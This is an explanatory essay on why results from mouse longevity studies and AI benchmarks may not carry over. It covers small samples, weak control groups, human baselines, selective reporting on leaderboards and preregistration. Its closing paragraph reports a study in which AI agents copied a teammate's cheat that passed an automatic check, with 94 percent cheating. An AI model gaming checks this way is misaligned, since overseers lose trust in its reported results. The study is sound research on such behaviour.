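Most claims about AI or aging fall between the hurricane forecasts and the worms, and three things make it more likely that a result will carry over. One is a shared mechanism, meaning that whatever produced the result in the test also operates in the setting that matters. Delayed cancer in mice is a poor basis for predicting a large gain in human lifespan, because cancer causes a smaller share of deaths in people than in mice. For AI systems, mechanism is usually a weak guide, because nobody can yet trace in detail how a large model reaches most of its answers. A high score may come from a clue in the answer options rather than from a general skill that would be useful elsewhere.

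Testing under conditions similar to the real work can partly make up for this. A company that wants to know whether an agent can handle its invoices will learn more from 50 of its own, including badly scanned ones, than from a famous benchmark. It should also copy the conditions around the task, such as how much time employees have to check the output. Checking was the bottleneck at Chen and Stratton's firms, and a test that ended when the code was written would have missed it. The control condition should match too, as the monkey trials suggest. An AI tool that looks excellent compared with an unaided novice may add little for an expert who already has a good tool.

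A record of past transfers is the most persuasive of the three because it doesn't depend on a theory of why the result should carry over. Parish and colleagues' 35 compounds are one such record, and it is discouraging. The hurricane center adds to its own record with every storm. An AI developer could build one by writing down, before each release, how much a benchmark gain should improve some measured piece of real work, and then publishing what happened. The record would need constant updating, since METR's trial of early-2025 tools was out of date within months. But it would be far easier to compile than the equivalent for aging, because a developer can try the same system it benchmarked in a real office and get results in weeks.

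## Small samples and weak comparison groups

A study can measure the right outcome in the right setting and still mislead if it has too few subjects or compares them with an unusually weak group. Both faults are common in aging research, where lifespan studies must follow each mouse until it dies. They also occur in AI evaluation, where a test may have 30 questions and the human baseline may come from people who rushed.

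### Why small studies exaggerate

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Chance can easily produce big differences in a small study, so only a very big difference counts as significant. If the true effect is modest, a small study can reach significance only by overestimating it.

Suppose a drug really adds 40 days to the average life of a mouse, and that individual lifespans have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 160 days. With n mice in each group, the typical error in the measured difference, called the standard error, is

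160 × √(2 ÷ n)

and a gain has to be about 1.96 times this size to be significant.

| Mice per group | Smallest significant gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average of the significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99 days | 12% | 124 days |
| 200 | 31 days | 71% | 48 days |

If 100 laboratories ran the small experiment, about 12 would find a significant gain. If journals published only those 12, readers would believe that the drug adds four months of life when it really adds less than six weeks. This can happen even if every laboratory does honest, careful work, and it may partly explain why smaller studies reported larger effects in Parish and colleagues' analysis.

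A significant result from a small study is also weaker evidence that the drug works at all. A useless drug would produce a significant gain 2.5 percent of the time, whatever the group size. So with 20 mice per group, a significant gain is about five times as likely from this drug as from a useless one, and with 200 it is 28 times as likely.

Very small groups are not rare in this field. In *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice*, De Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues (2018) re-examined 54 genetic experiments and found groups of 10 to 146 animals.

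### The 900-day rule

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose that mice of a certain strain typically live 850 days, but that one laboratory's control group has bad luck and lives only 790. If the laboratory gives other mice a useless drug, they will probably live about 850 days, and the drug will appear to have added 60 days, or nearly 8 percent. (A trial with no control group, such as TRIIM, can't tell a rebound of this kind from a real effect.)

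Control mice may also die early for reasons other than luck, such as crowded cages, a poor diet or an inherited disease. The treated mice share the problem, so a drug that relieves it will lengthen their lives without slowing aging.

Pabis, Barardo and colleagues (2024) propose a simple safeguard, the 900-day rule, in *The impact of short-lived controls on the interpretation of lifespan experiments*. They collected the lifespans of untreated mice from published studies and found a median of 801 days for C57BL/6, the most popular inbred strain. For UM-HET3, a genetically mixed type, the median was 883 days for females and 800 for males. But these figures include many groups that died early, presumably because of poor conditions, and some laboratories known for good care consistently report lifespans closer to 900 days. Pabis and colleagues therefore take about 900 days as the lifespan of a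 healthy untreated mouse.

A treatment meets the rule if the controls live between 850 and 950 days and the treated mice live significantly longer, or if the treated mice live beyond 950 days, however long the controls live. Pabis and colleagues call a treatment "longevity-normalizing" if it only brings short-lived mice up to a normal lifespan.

The lifespans of untreated mice vary enough to make weak comparison groups a serious concern. In *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies*, Spiridonova, Kriukov and colleagues (2024) found that the median for untreated males of a single strain ranged from 600 to 980 days across published studies. A successful treatment generally adds no more than 15 percent. In most of the well-known experiments they checked, the treated mice outlived their own controls but not the longest-lived untreated mice in another laboratory. Rapamycin was an exception.

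Mouse studies of rapamycin show both the problem with weak comparison groups and why researchers still trust the drug. In a table of these studies that Lamming (2026) compiled in *Bench to bedside*, the largest gain in lifespan, 43 percent, came from males whose controls lived only 509 days. In another study, the controls lived 954 days, and a lower dose of rapamycin did not help the males. But rapamycin also lengthened life by 26 percent in females whose controls lived 896 days, a gain that is hard to attribute to sickly controls.

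### Testing the rule against luck

The best data on the effect of short-lived controls come from the US National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program, which tests each drug at three sites and usually in both sexes. Pabis and colleagues analyzed 68 drugs in 395 combinations of drug, sex and site. Drugs tended to show smaller benefits when the controls lived longer (correlation −0.27).

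Some of this correlation comes from how the benefit is calculated, which is the lifespan of the treated mice minus that of the controls. If bad luck shortens the controls' lifespan, the apparent benefit rises by the same amount. If every drug were useless, all groups were the same size and only luck made them differ, the correlation would be −1 ÷ √2, or about −0.71. So a correlation of −0.27 could easily arise even if drugs did no more for unhealthy mice than for healthy ones.

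Pabis and colleagues created imaginary experiments to find out how much was luck. For each real experiment, they drew two random groups of untreated mice from the same site and year and labeled one group "treated". Neither group received a drug, so any link between control lifespan and benefit had to be a statistical artifact. The line through the imaginary results was almost parallel to the line through the real ones, so regression to the mean was enough to explain the pattern in the program's data.

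They got a different answer for caloric restriction. Other researchers had put mice from 39 inbred strains on a restricted diet, with only about five mice per group, so regression to the mean should have been strong. The imaginary experiments showed a strong effect, but the real effect was significantly stronger among females. The diet seems to have helped short-lived strains more than luck can explain, and strains that lived beyond 900 days gained nothing. Males showed the same tendency, but it fell just short of significance.

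The rule is useful whichever explanation is right, since a short-lived control group is a warning sign in both cases. But luck can also help a drug pass. Ten compounds in the program passed in at least one group of mice. When Pabis and colleagues pooled the three sites, only rapamycin, alone or in combination, still passed, and only in females. They also checked whether the rule predicts success in the program. Only two compounds had lengthened life in long-lived mice in earlier studies, and both then succeeded, which is encouraging but very little evidence. They also point out that many people don't live in ideal conditions either, so a drug that only restores a normal lifespan could still be worth taking.

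### Diabetics who seemed to outlive everyone else

Metformin passed the 900-day rule in one of 20 mouse studies, compared with 16 of 30 for rapamycin. Its reputation as an anti-aging drug comes more from a surprising comparison in people, and that result also depended on the choice of control group.

In *Can people with type 2 diabetes live longer than people without diabetes?* (2014), Bannister, Holden and colleagues used British family doctors' records to follow 78,241 people who had started treatment for type 2 diabetes with metformin. They matched each patient with a person without diabetes who was about the same age and had the same sex, smoking status, cancer history and medical practice. The metformin patients died at a rate of 14.4 per 1,000 a year, and the people without diabetes at 15.2. After adjusting for other differences in health, the researchers estimated that median survival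 was 15 percent lower in the people without diabetes. Cardiff University announced in its press release, *Can people with type 2 diabetes live longer?* (2014), that the drug could benefit people without diabetes.

With so many patients, random error was a minor problem. But half of the participants were in the study for 2.4 years or less, and only about 4 percent of all participants died. The 15 percent figure therefore comes from a statistical model that projected survival far beyond the observed period.

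Keys, Hallas and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin*, identify two features of the comparison that may also have favored metformin. Bannister and colleagues stopped counting patients soon after they changed treatment, so the metformin group tended to lose people whose diabetes got worse, and their later deaths weren't counted. Bannister and colleagues also limited the controls to people who never developed diabetes later in the records.

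That requirement makes the controls look less healthy than they were. Take 1,000 people without diabetes, of whom 100 die over the next few years and 200 others develop diabetes and survive. The true death rate is 10 percent. If researchers remove the 200 who became diabetic, 100 of the remaining 800 have died, and the rate rises to 12.5 percent. People who die early can't go on to develop diabetes, so they all stay in the group.

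*Reassessing the evidence of a survival advantage in Type 2 diabetes* (2022) repeated the comparison with Danish national registers and found the opposite. After adjustment for other illnesses and social circumstances, people who started on metformin died at a rate 32 percent higher than people without diabetes (uncertainty range 16 to 50 percent). The study also compared twins when only one of the pair had diabetes, which controls for much of the influence of genes and upbringing. Twins on metformin died at a rate 64 percent higher than their twins without diabetes, although the uncertainty range was much wider (10 to 146 percent).

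The disagreement remains partly unexplained. Keys and colleagues report that most death rates in the British and Danish studies were identical, except that the British metformin patients died at a rate 43 percent lower than the Danish ones. Extensive checks did not turn up a reason. Welsh records suggest that the length of follow-up matters. Stevenson-Hoare, Leonenko and Escott-Price (2023), in *Comparison of long-term effects of metformin on longevity*, found that metformin patients outlived their controls in the first year, had no clear advantage by the third and did worse after that. Over 20 years their survival time was 18 percent shorter. (Their main analysis also excluded anyone who later developed diabetes from the controls, which may account for the early advantage.)

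None of these studies isolates the effect of metformin, because the people who took it had diabetes and the controls did not. A randomized trial can avoid this problem, and Keys and colleagues describe one in 3,234 people with raised blood sugar who were not yet diabetic. After about 20 years, 453 of them had died, and the death rate in the metformin group was 0.99 times that in the placebo group. Some of the placebo group later took metformin too, which would hide part of any benefit, but they took it for far less time. Metformin may still have a small effect on lifespan, but there is no longer a good reason to expect the large one that the British comparison implied.

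### What 114 people on rapamycin could settle

Randomized groups are comparable on average, but they can still be small. The PEARL trial gave healthy volunteers aged 50 to 85 a weekly capsule containing 0, 5 or 10 milligrams of rapamycin for 48 weeks. *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 114 people who finished. All the authors work for AgelessRx, the online medical company that ran the trial.

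Rapamycin made no significant difference to fat around the internal organs, the main outcome chosen in advance. It could still affect such fat, because among men on the higher dose, the uncertainty range for the difference from placebo ran from 35 percentage points less fat to 26 points more. The trial was also weaker than planned because the capsules delivered only about a third as much rapamycin to the blood as the standard product.

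The result that attracted attention was that women on the higher dose gained lean tissue, which includes muscle. Their odds of improvement were 28 times those of women on placebo, with an uncertainty range of 2.4 to 324. There were only eight women in the higher-dose group. The published figures match what one would get if seven of those eight women improved, compared with three of the 15 on placebo:

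(7 ÷ 1) ÷ (3 ÷ 12) = 28

If one more of the eight had failed to improve, the odds ratio would have fallen to (6 ÷ 2) ÷ (3 ÷ 12) = 12. The same table contains 24 comparisons, so about one would probably have been significant even if rapamycin did nothing. Two were significant: this one and another showing that people on the lower dose were less likely to improve their bone density.

The mouse example suggests that small numbers weaken the case for rapamycin, because a significant result is more likely to be a fluke or an exaggeration when a study is too small to detect a realistic effect. Moel and colleagues write that the small numbers may instead strengthen the case, since "any evidence of efficacy with such small numbers is decidedly unexpected". Lamming describes a later trial that gives another reason for caution. Forty sedentary adults followed an exercise program, and after 13 weeks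 those on rapamycin could stand up from a chair fewer times than those on placebo.

The placebo group was still useful. Emotional well-being improved by 5.2 points among people on the lower dose, and the paper's summary lists this among the benefits, but it also improved by 4.3 points on placebo. Without the placebo group, the whole 5.2-point improvement would have looked like an effect of the drug.

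PEARL is most informative about common side effects. Similar numbers of people in all three groups reported problems, and serious events were no more common on rapamycin than on placebo, although stomach and bowel complaints were more frequent on the drug. This is good evidence that low weekly doses don't make many healthy people ill within a year. But the trial could easily have missed rarer harms. Seventy-five people took rapamycin to the end, so a side effect that affects one person in 100 would have had a 47 percent chance of affecting none of them.

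### Error bars for a benchmark

A benchmark is also a sample. Nobody cares much about the particular questions on it, but people do care how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. If the questions are independent of one another and a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 80 percent on 30 questions, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or 7.3 percentage points. The usual 95 percent uncertainty range extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 66 to 94 percent. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the range narrows to about 76 to 84 percent.

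With so few questions, regression to the mean can look like improvement. Suppose a model whose true level is 80 percent scores 73 percent on the 30 questions by chance. If its developers make a change that has no effect and run the test again, the score will most likely be near 80 percent. They could guard against this by running the old version again alongside the new one, just as a laboratory should raise its control mice at the same time as the treated ones.

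When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Say model A gets 400 of 500 right and model B gets 415, a lead of 3 points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. But suppose they get the same result on 465 questions, while B alone is right on 25 and A alone on 10. The standard error is then only 1.2 points, and the lead is statistically significant. If a developer publishes only the two totals, no one else can do this calculation.

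Repeated runs help less than one might expect. Models usually answer with some randomness, so developers often run a short test ten times and average the scores. Ten runs of 30 questions produce 300 answers, but there are still only 30 questions. The squared standard error has two parts:

(variance between questions ÷ n) + (variance within a question ÷ nk)

where k is the number of runs. Only the second part shrinks with more runs. In the 80 percent example the two variances add up to 0.16. If 0.10 of this comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.06 from the model's randomness, ten runs reduce the standard error from 7.3 points to 5.9. Treating the 300 answers as 300 separate questions would give 2.3, which is far too optimistic.

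The right error bar also depends on the claim. If a developer says only that the model scores 80 percent on these 30 questions, the difficulty of other questions is irrelevant, and ten runs reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. If the developer says that the model can solve problems of this kind, the difficulty of other questions matters, and the standard error is 5.9 points.

Related questions cause a similar problem. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from just 12 software projects. A model that misunderstands the passage or the project will tend to get several questions wrong together. With groups of m questions and a correlation of r between answers in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

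√(1 + (m − 1)r)

If a benchmark has 500 questions in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 1.8 points to 3.1. The benchmark is then only as informative as 167 unrelated questions. These error bars also don't account for leaked answers or faulty questions, which affect the score however many questions there are.

### Which humans, and how hard did they try?

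An AI's test score often means little without a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. The choice of people can change the result of the comparison as much as the choice of control mice can in a longevity study.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the comparison to February test takers, many of whom had failed the exam the previous July and who score well below test takers overall. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group.

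| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score of 298 is comfortably above the pass mark, so the claim that it could pass the exam holds in every row, although Martínez questioned how reliable the essay grades were. The claim that it outperformed nine out of ten aspiring lawyers depended on comparing it with an unusually weak group. This mistake is just as easy to make with newer models.

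In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons, including claims of "super-human" performance. They recommend that evaluators define the population they want to compare the model with, recruit enough people from it, give people and models comparable tasks and instructions, and report their methods. A baseline of three graduate students, for instance, has a large error bar, which developers rarely show next to the model's.

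A fair time limit is particularly hard to set. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same research-engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the people when each had two hours, but the people scored twice as high as the best agent when each had 32. Even with equal time, an evaluator could have made either side look better by reporting only one comparison. The numbers are out of date, but evaluators should still test several time limits, or choose the one that matches the job in question.

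The comparison group's tools and motivation matter too. A programmer who can't use a search engine is a weak control for an agent that can, and someone paid a flat fee per question has little reason to check an answer. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of persuasion were a stronger comparison group because they had preparation time and prize money.

Comparisons with other models should get the same care. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and computing time. A developer may spend weeks on this for its own model but run a competitor's with the default settings. The competitor is then a weak comparison group, like the short-lived mice. The news reports that compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model on ARC-AGI-3 made this mistake, since the two scores came from different harnesses. It would be fairest to publish two comparisons,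 one in which all the models use the same setup and one in which each uses the best setup anyone has found for it, with a similar budget.

### A tie with professional forecasters

A 2026 comparison by Metaculus avoids most of these problems. Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and earn more points the higher the probability they gave to what happened. It compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

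The humans here were specialists at this task, so weak opponents can't fully explain why the bots did well. As with the hurricane forecasts, the answers could not have leaked into any model's training data. Both sides were teams of ten, so neither had the advantage of combining more forecasts, which usually improves accuracy. One remaining risk is how the "ten best" bots are chosen from a larger field. If organizers pick bots for their results on the same questions they use for the comparison, some will qualify through luck and the team's score will be too high. Organizers can prevent this by using separate questions to pick the bots.

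A statistical tie means that the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, not that the two sides are equally good. PEARL's result for fat was also a tie, and it was compatible with a large effect in either direction. The Metaculus result is better supported, because the gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, after the professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier. Two close results in a row make it unlikely that the bots' summer result was just luck. They suggest that a team of the best bots now forecasts about as well as a team of professionals on questions like these, but they don't yet show that it forecasts better.

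## Choosing which results to report

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they turned out, without telling readers about the others. It inflates results in the same way that picking the best forecasting bots by their scores on the comparison questions does.

Selective reporting means publishing the best of several analyses as though it were the only one. It differs from fraud, which involves inventing or altering data. A selectively reported result can be accurate, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same data will get the same answer. Selective reporting also differs from exploration, which science needs. A researcher who tries 20 analyses, says so, and treats the best one as an idea for the next experiment has misled nobody.

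### Sixteen clocks and ten models

Take a treatment that does nothing, and a team that measures its effect with 16 epigenetic clocks, the number in the TranslAGE database. Each clock has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which is a significant change that comes from luck alone. If the clocks were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent. Real clocks tend to move together, so they offer fewer separate chances. If every pair had a correlation of 0.6, the figure would drop to about 32 percent. That is still more than six times the risk a reader would assume from a paper that mentioned only one clock.

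Picking the highest of several scores also exaggerates a model's ability. When equally good versions of an AI model take the same test, their scores differ by luck, and the top score is usually well above their shared ability level. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score's expected lead over that level is as follows.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected lead of the best over the average |
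|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

### When only one clock moves

In *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three small studies in which a single clock had fallen significantly. In one, 19 people followed an eight-week program of diet, exercise and supplements. In another, 30 people spent 18 months on a low-carbohydrate diet with exercise. In the third, 14 women took folic acid and vitamin B12 for two years. The reanalysis covered 12 clocks for each study, and no other clock fell significantly in any of them. In the vitamin study, ten of the other 11 rose. In the eight-week program, even the original drop was no longer significant when recalculated.

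The vitamin study also involved choosing a subgroup. The 14 women all had the same version of a particular gene, and the original team had found its effect in them.

To learn what a real change looks like, Borrus and colleagues tested the 12 clocks on events that should make people biologically older: major surgery, radiotherapy (sometimes with chemotherapy) and Covid infection. At least four clocks rose significantly after each event. Clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging rose in 16 of 18 tests, while clocks trained on calendar age rose in only three of 18. Versions designed to reduce measurement noise also did better.

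The researchers concluded from this that a result is more believable if the low-noise clocks respond, if the clocks trained on mortality or pace of aging respond, and if several clocks move in the same direction. They also recommend averaging all 12 clocks for each person. This average rose after all three harmful events and did not change significantly in the three single-clock studies. It fell in people on two versions of the Mediterranean diet and in people who gave up alcohol for three weeks.

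The average is a useful safeguard because it leaves a research team with far fewer results to choose from. But the criteria came from exploratory work, and Borrus and colleagues looked for treatments that met them instead of testing the criteria on a fresh set. A single clock can also be right when others don't agree with it. The CALERIE diet trial does badly on the third criterion because the reading fell on only one of three clocks, but its investigators published all three results, so readers could judge for themselves.

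The Bonferroni correction is a stricter safeguard that divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 12 clocks, each result would have to fall below 0.42 percent. The low-carbohydrate diet result passed, but the vitamin result did not. Borrus and colleagues consider the correction too strict for clocks whose results are correlated, and prefer their own criteria. That is reasonable, but a result that passes an overly strict test deserves more attention. The diet may have affected something that only one clock detects, and repeating the study could settle whether it did.

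### A second test on the same mice

Researchers are harder to judge when they have a good scientific reason for trying another analysis. The Interventions Testing Program normally uses the log-rank test to decide whether a drug lengthens mouse lives. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* (Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues, 2024) applied a different test to the program's old data and found significant benefits that the usual one had missed.

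Both tests go through the deaths in order of age. At each age they compare the number of deaths in the treated group with the number one would expect if the drug did nothing, and add up the differences:

total = sum of weight × (actual deaths − expected deaths)

The log-rank test weights every death equally, while the Gehan test weights each death by roughly the number of mice still alive. The metformin experiment began with 442 male mice, so in the Gehan test the first death counted about ten times as much as a death when 44 were left. The log-rank test is best at detecting a drug that lowers the risk of death by the same proportion at every age, and the Gehan test is better at detecting one that helps mainly in early and middle life.

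Jiang and colleagues tested 132 combinations of drug, dose, sex and group of mice. Six became significant. (The p-value is the chance that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large.)

| Compound | Change in median lifespan | Log-rank p-value | Gehan p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, males | +8% | 0.35 | 0.0495 |
| Enalapril, a blood pressure drug, males | +7% | 0.22 | 0.046 |
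| Green tea extract, females | +7% | 0.37 | 0.034 |
| Caffeic acid phenethyl ester, females | +5% | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| 17-DMAG, males | +7% | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| 1,3-butanediol, males | +9% | 0.11 | 0.025 |

The choice of test is defensible. Some treatments work only for part of life. Castration before puberty lowers the death rate of male mice until about the median age of death, but not after that. For metformin, enalapril and green tea extract, the effect on death rates changed significantly with age, and the log-rank test is weakest at detecting effects like these. Jiang and colleagues point out that other scientists rarely pursue a drug once the program has reported that it doesn't work, so missing one that does can be a serious mistake.

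However, Jiang and colleagues chose the new test after looking at the survival curves, which already seemed to show benefits fading with age. The six results that became significant under the new test all have p-values between 0.025 and 0.05, and 132 tests of useless compounds would produce about three significant benefits by luck. The paper mentions a correction for the number of tests but doesn't make clear whether these p-values include it. If they don't, a standard correction would make all six results non-significant unless about half of the 132 results were significant. Four other results, including those for two doses of the diabetes drug acarbose in females, were significant under the log-rank test but not under the new one. The paper reports these losses, but a team that counted a drug as a success if it passed either test would have gained six results and lost none.

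Enalapril has some support from outside the re-analysis, since captopril, a drug of the same type, later lengthened the lives of male mice by the log-rank test. Metformin only just passed. To confirm the result, the program would have to treat a new group of mice and commit in advance to judging the outcome by the Gehan test. Even then, it would show only that metformin prevents some deaths in middle age, not that it slows aging throughout life.

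### Twenty-seven private models

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the operator let companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its April 2025 release of the Llama 4 models.

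To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.)

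*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, argues that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their uncertainty ranges overlapped. That is true, but a company that keeps only its highest score benefits from this noise. The ranges extended about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 22 points too high.

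LMArena's objection to the paper's largest figure is stronger. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation of the gain from testing several versions. In one passage they reported about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that such numbers depend entirely on how much spread the researchers assume. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the versions are equally good, that gain corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with so many votes.

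LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for everyone. Here it helps to separate luck from real differences. Suppose ten versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 15 points, and measurement error adds another 11. The combined spread is

√(15² + 11²) ≈ 18.6 points

so the winner should score about 29 points above the average. Of these, about 19 points are real and 10 are luck. Once the company releases the winner and new visitors vote on it, the 10 points disappear and the 19 remain.

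But new votes can't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417, which was earned by an "experimental chat version" and put it in second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), although the gaps between neighboring models were often tiny. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when the leaderboard adjusted for style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to please voters.

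The episode looks more like selective reporting than fraud, because Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental and it denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

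The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If a company gets a score early by promising a release, and the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but companies may still test many versions privately, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, such as to three at a time. Unless every score is published, readers can't tell how many versions a company tried.

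### What a release announcement leaves out

A developer writing its own release announcement has even more freedom, including over which benchmarks to report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of math problems. Indian models do best on these two tests. One innocent explanation is that several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so the test can hardly separate them. But a developer might also drop a benchmark to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison, and readers can't tell which reason applies from the missing score alone.

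Comparing the benchmarks that several developers chose can partly correct for selective reporting. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the main benchmark tables from five releases, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. This excludes benchmarks that only one company chose to report, but not those that make every company's models look good.

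The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model averages 80 percent on a 30-question test, and its score varies by 4.5 points from run to run. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, readers will see about 85 percent. OpenAI made a similar choice in its table for GPT-6 Astra, which gives the best score at any effort setting. Because OpenAI disclosed this, the table is a fair account of what the model can reach. But a customer who always uses one setting should expect somewhat lower scores, partly because different tests may have favored different settings.

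A model's score can also depend on which answer formats the tester accepts. After the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", another Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on its index, while Maverick rose by one point. Outsiders can check such choices, but *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that they do so weeks or months after a release, when most of the publicity is over.

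### Registering the question first

Medicine's main remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis, main measure and analysis before seeing the data. Investigators enter a trial in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and readers can later compare the paper with the entry. Investigators can still report other results, but they can't present one as the main finding without readers being able to tell. The main outcome chosen in advance for the PEARL trial of rapamycin was fat around the organs, so readers could see that the trial wasn't designed to test the gain in lean tissue among eight women.

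In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two did. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, while all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one, so nearly half might have reported a success if they had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize.

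Other things changed as well. Approvals of new heart drugs began to fall around 1998, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so registration probably came too late to affect their design, though it could still limit what they reported. A rough sorting suggests that 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a marker as their outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. But this shift can't explain the decline, because successes also fell among the trials that used clinical outcomes, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

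Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have had mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favorable results in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference for new cancer drugs, perhaps because companies began by registering the trials they expected to succeed. Registration probably explains part of the drop that Kaplan and Irvin found, but nobody knows how much.

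### What an AI laboratory could register

An AI developer could post a similar plan before it tests a new model. There is no standard form for such a plan, but the choices already described suggest what it should contain.

| Choice | What the developer would fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability in question, and the result that would count against it |
| Model | The exact version, or the rule for choosing among versions |
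| Benchmarks | Every test it will run, with a promise to report them all |
| Setup | The harness, tools, effort setting and budget, including those for competitors' models |
| Runs | How many, and whether the headline figure is the average or the best |

When investigators register a drug trial, the patients' results don't exist yet, but an AI developer can run a benchmark first and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way around this problem for researchers who use language models to classify data. These researchers can reword their instructions until the model gives the answer they want. Under the proposed rule, they register their instructions and then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the paper's registered test, six of the seven setups that had produced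 a false result on an existing model did not do so on the next one. The sample is small, but the idea is sound. A developer could reverse the procedure by registering a model and then testing it on questions that nobody has written yet, or on events that haven't happened, as hurricane forecasters do.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. A developer that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased product can publish a hash of its plan, which is a short code computed from the text. Any edit to the text would change the code, so once the developer releases the plan, anyone can check that it matches the hash. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) fixed its plan this way in October. The registry would have to list every hash a developer submitted. Otherwise, the developer could register several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

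*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that preregistration is practical for large experiments on AI. It used 17 preregistered experiments and about 20,000 agents to test whether AI agents copy cheating from one another. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had passed the automatic check, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Vaid dated and explained later changes, and states that the analysis combining the experiments was planned only after they were finished. The paper also reports results that weaken the main finding, such as that Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

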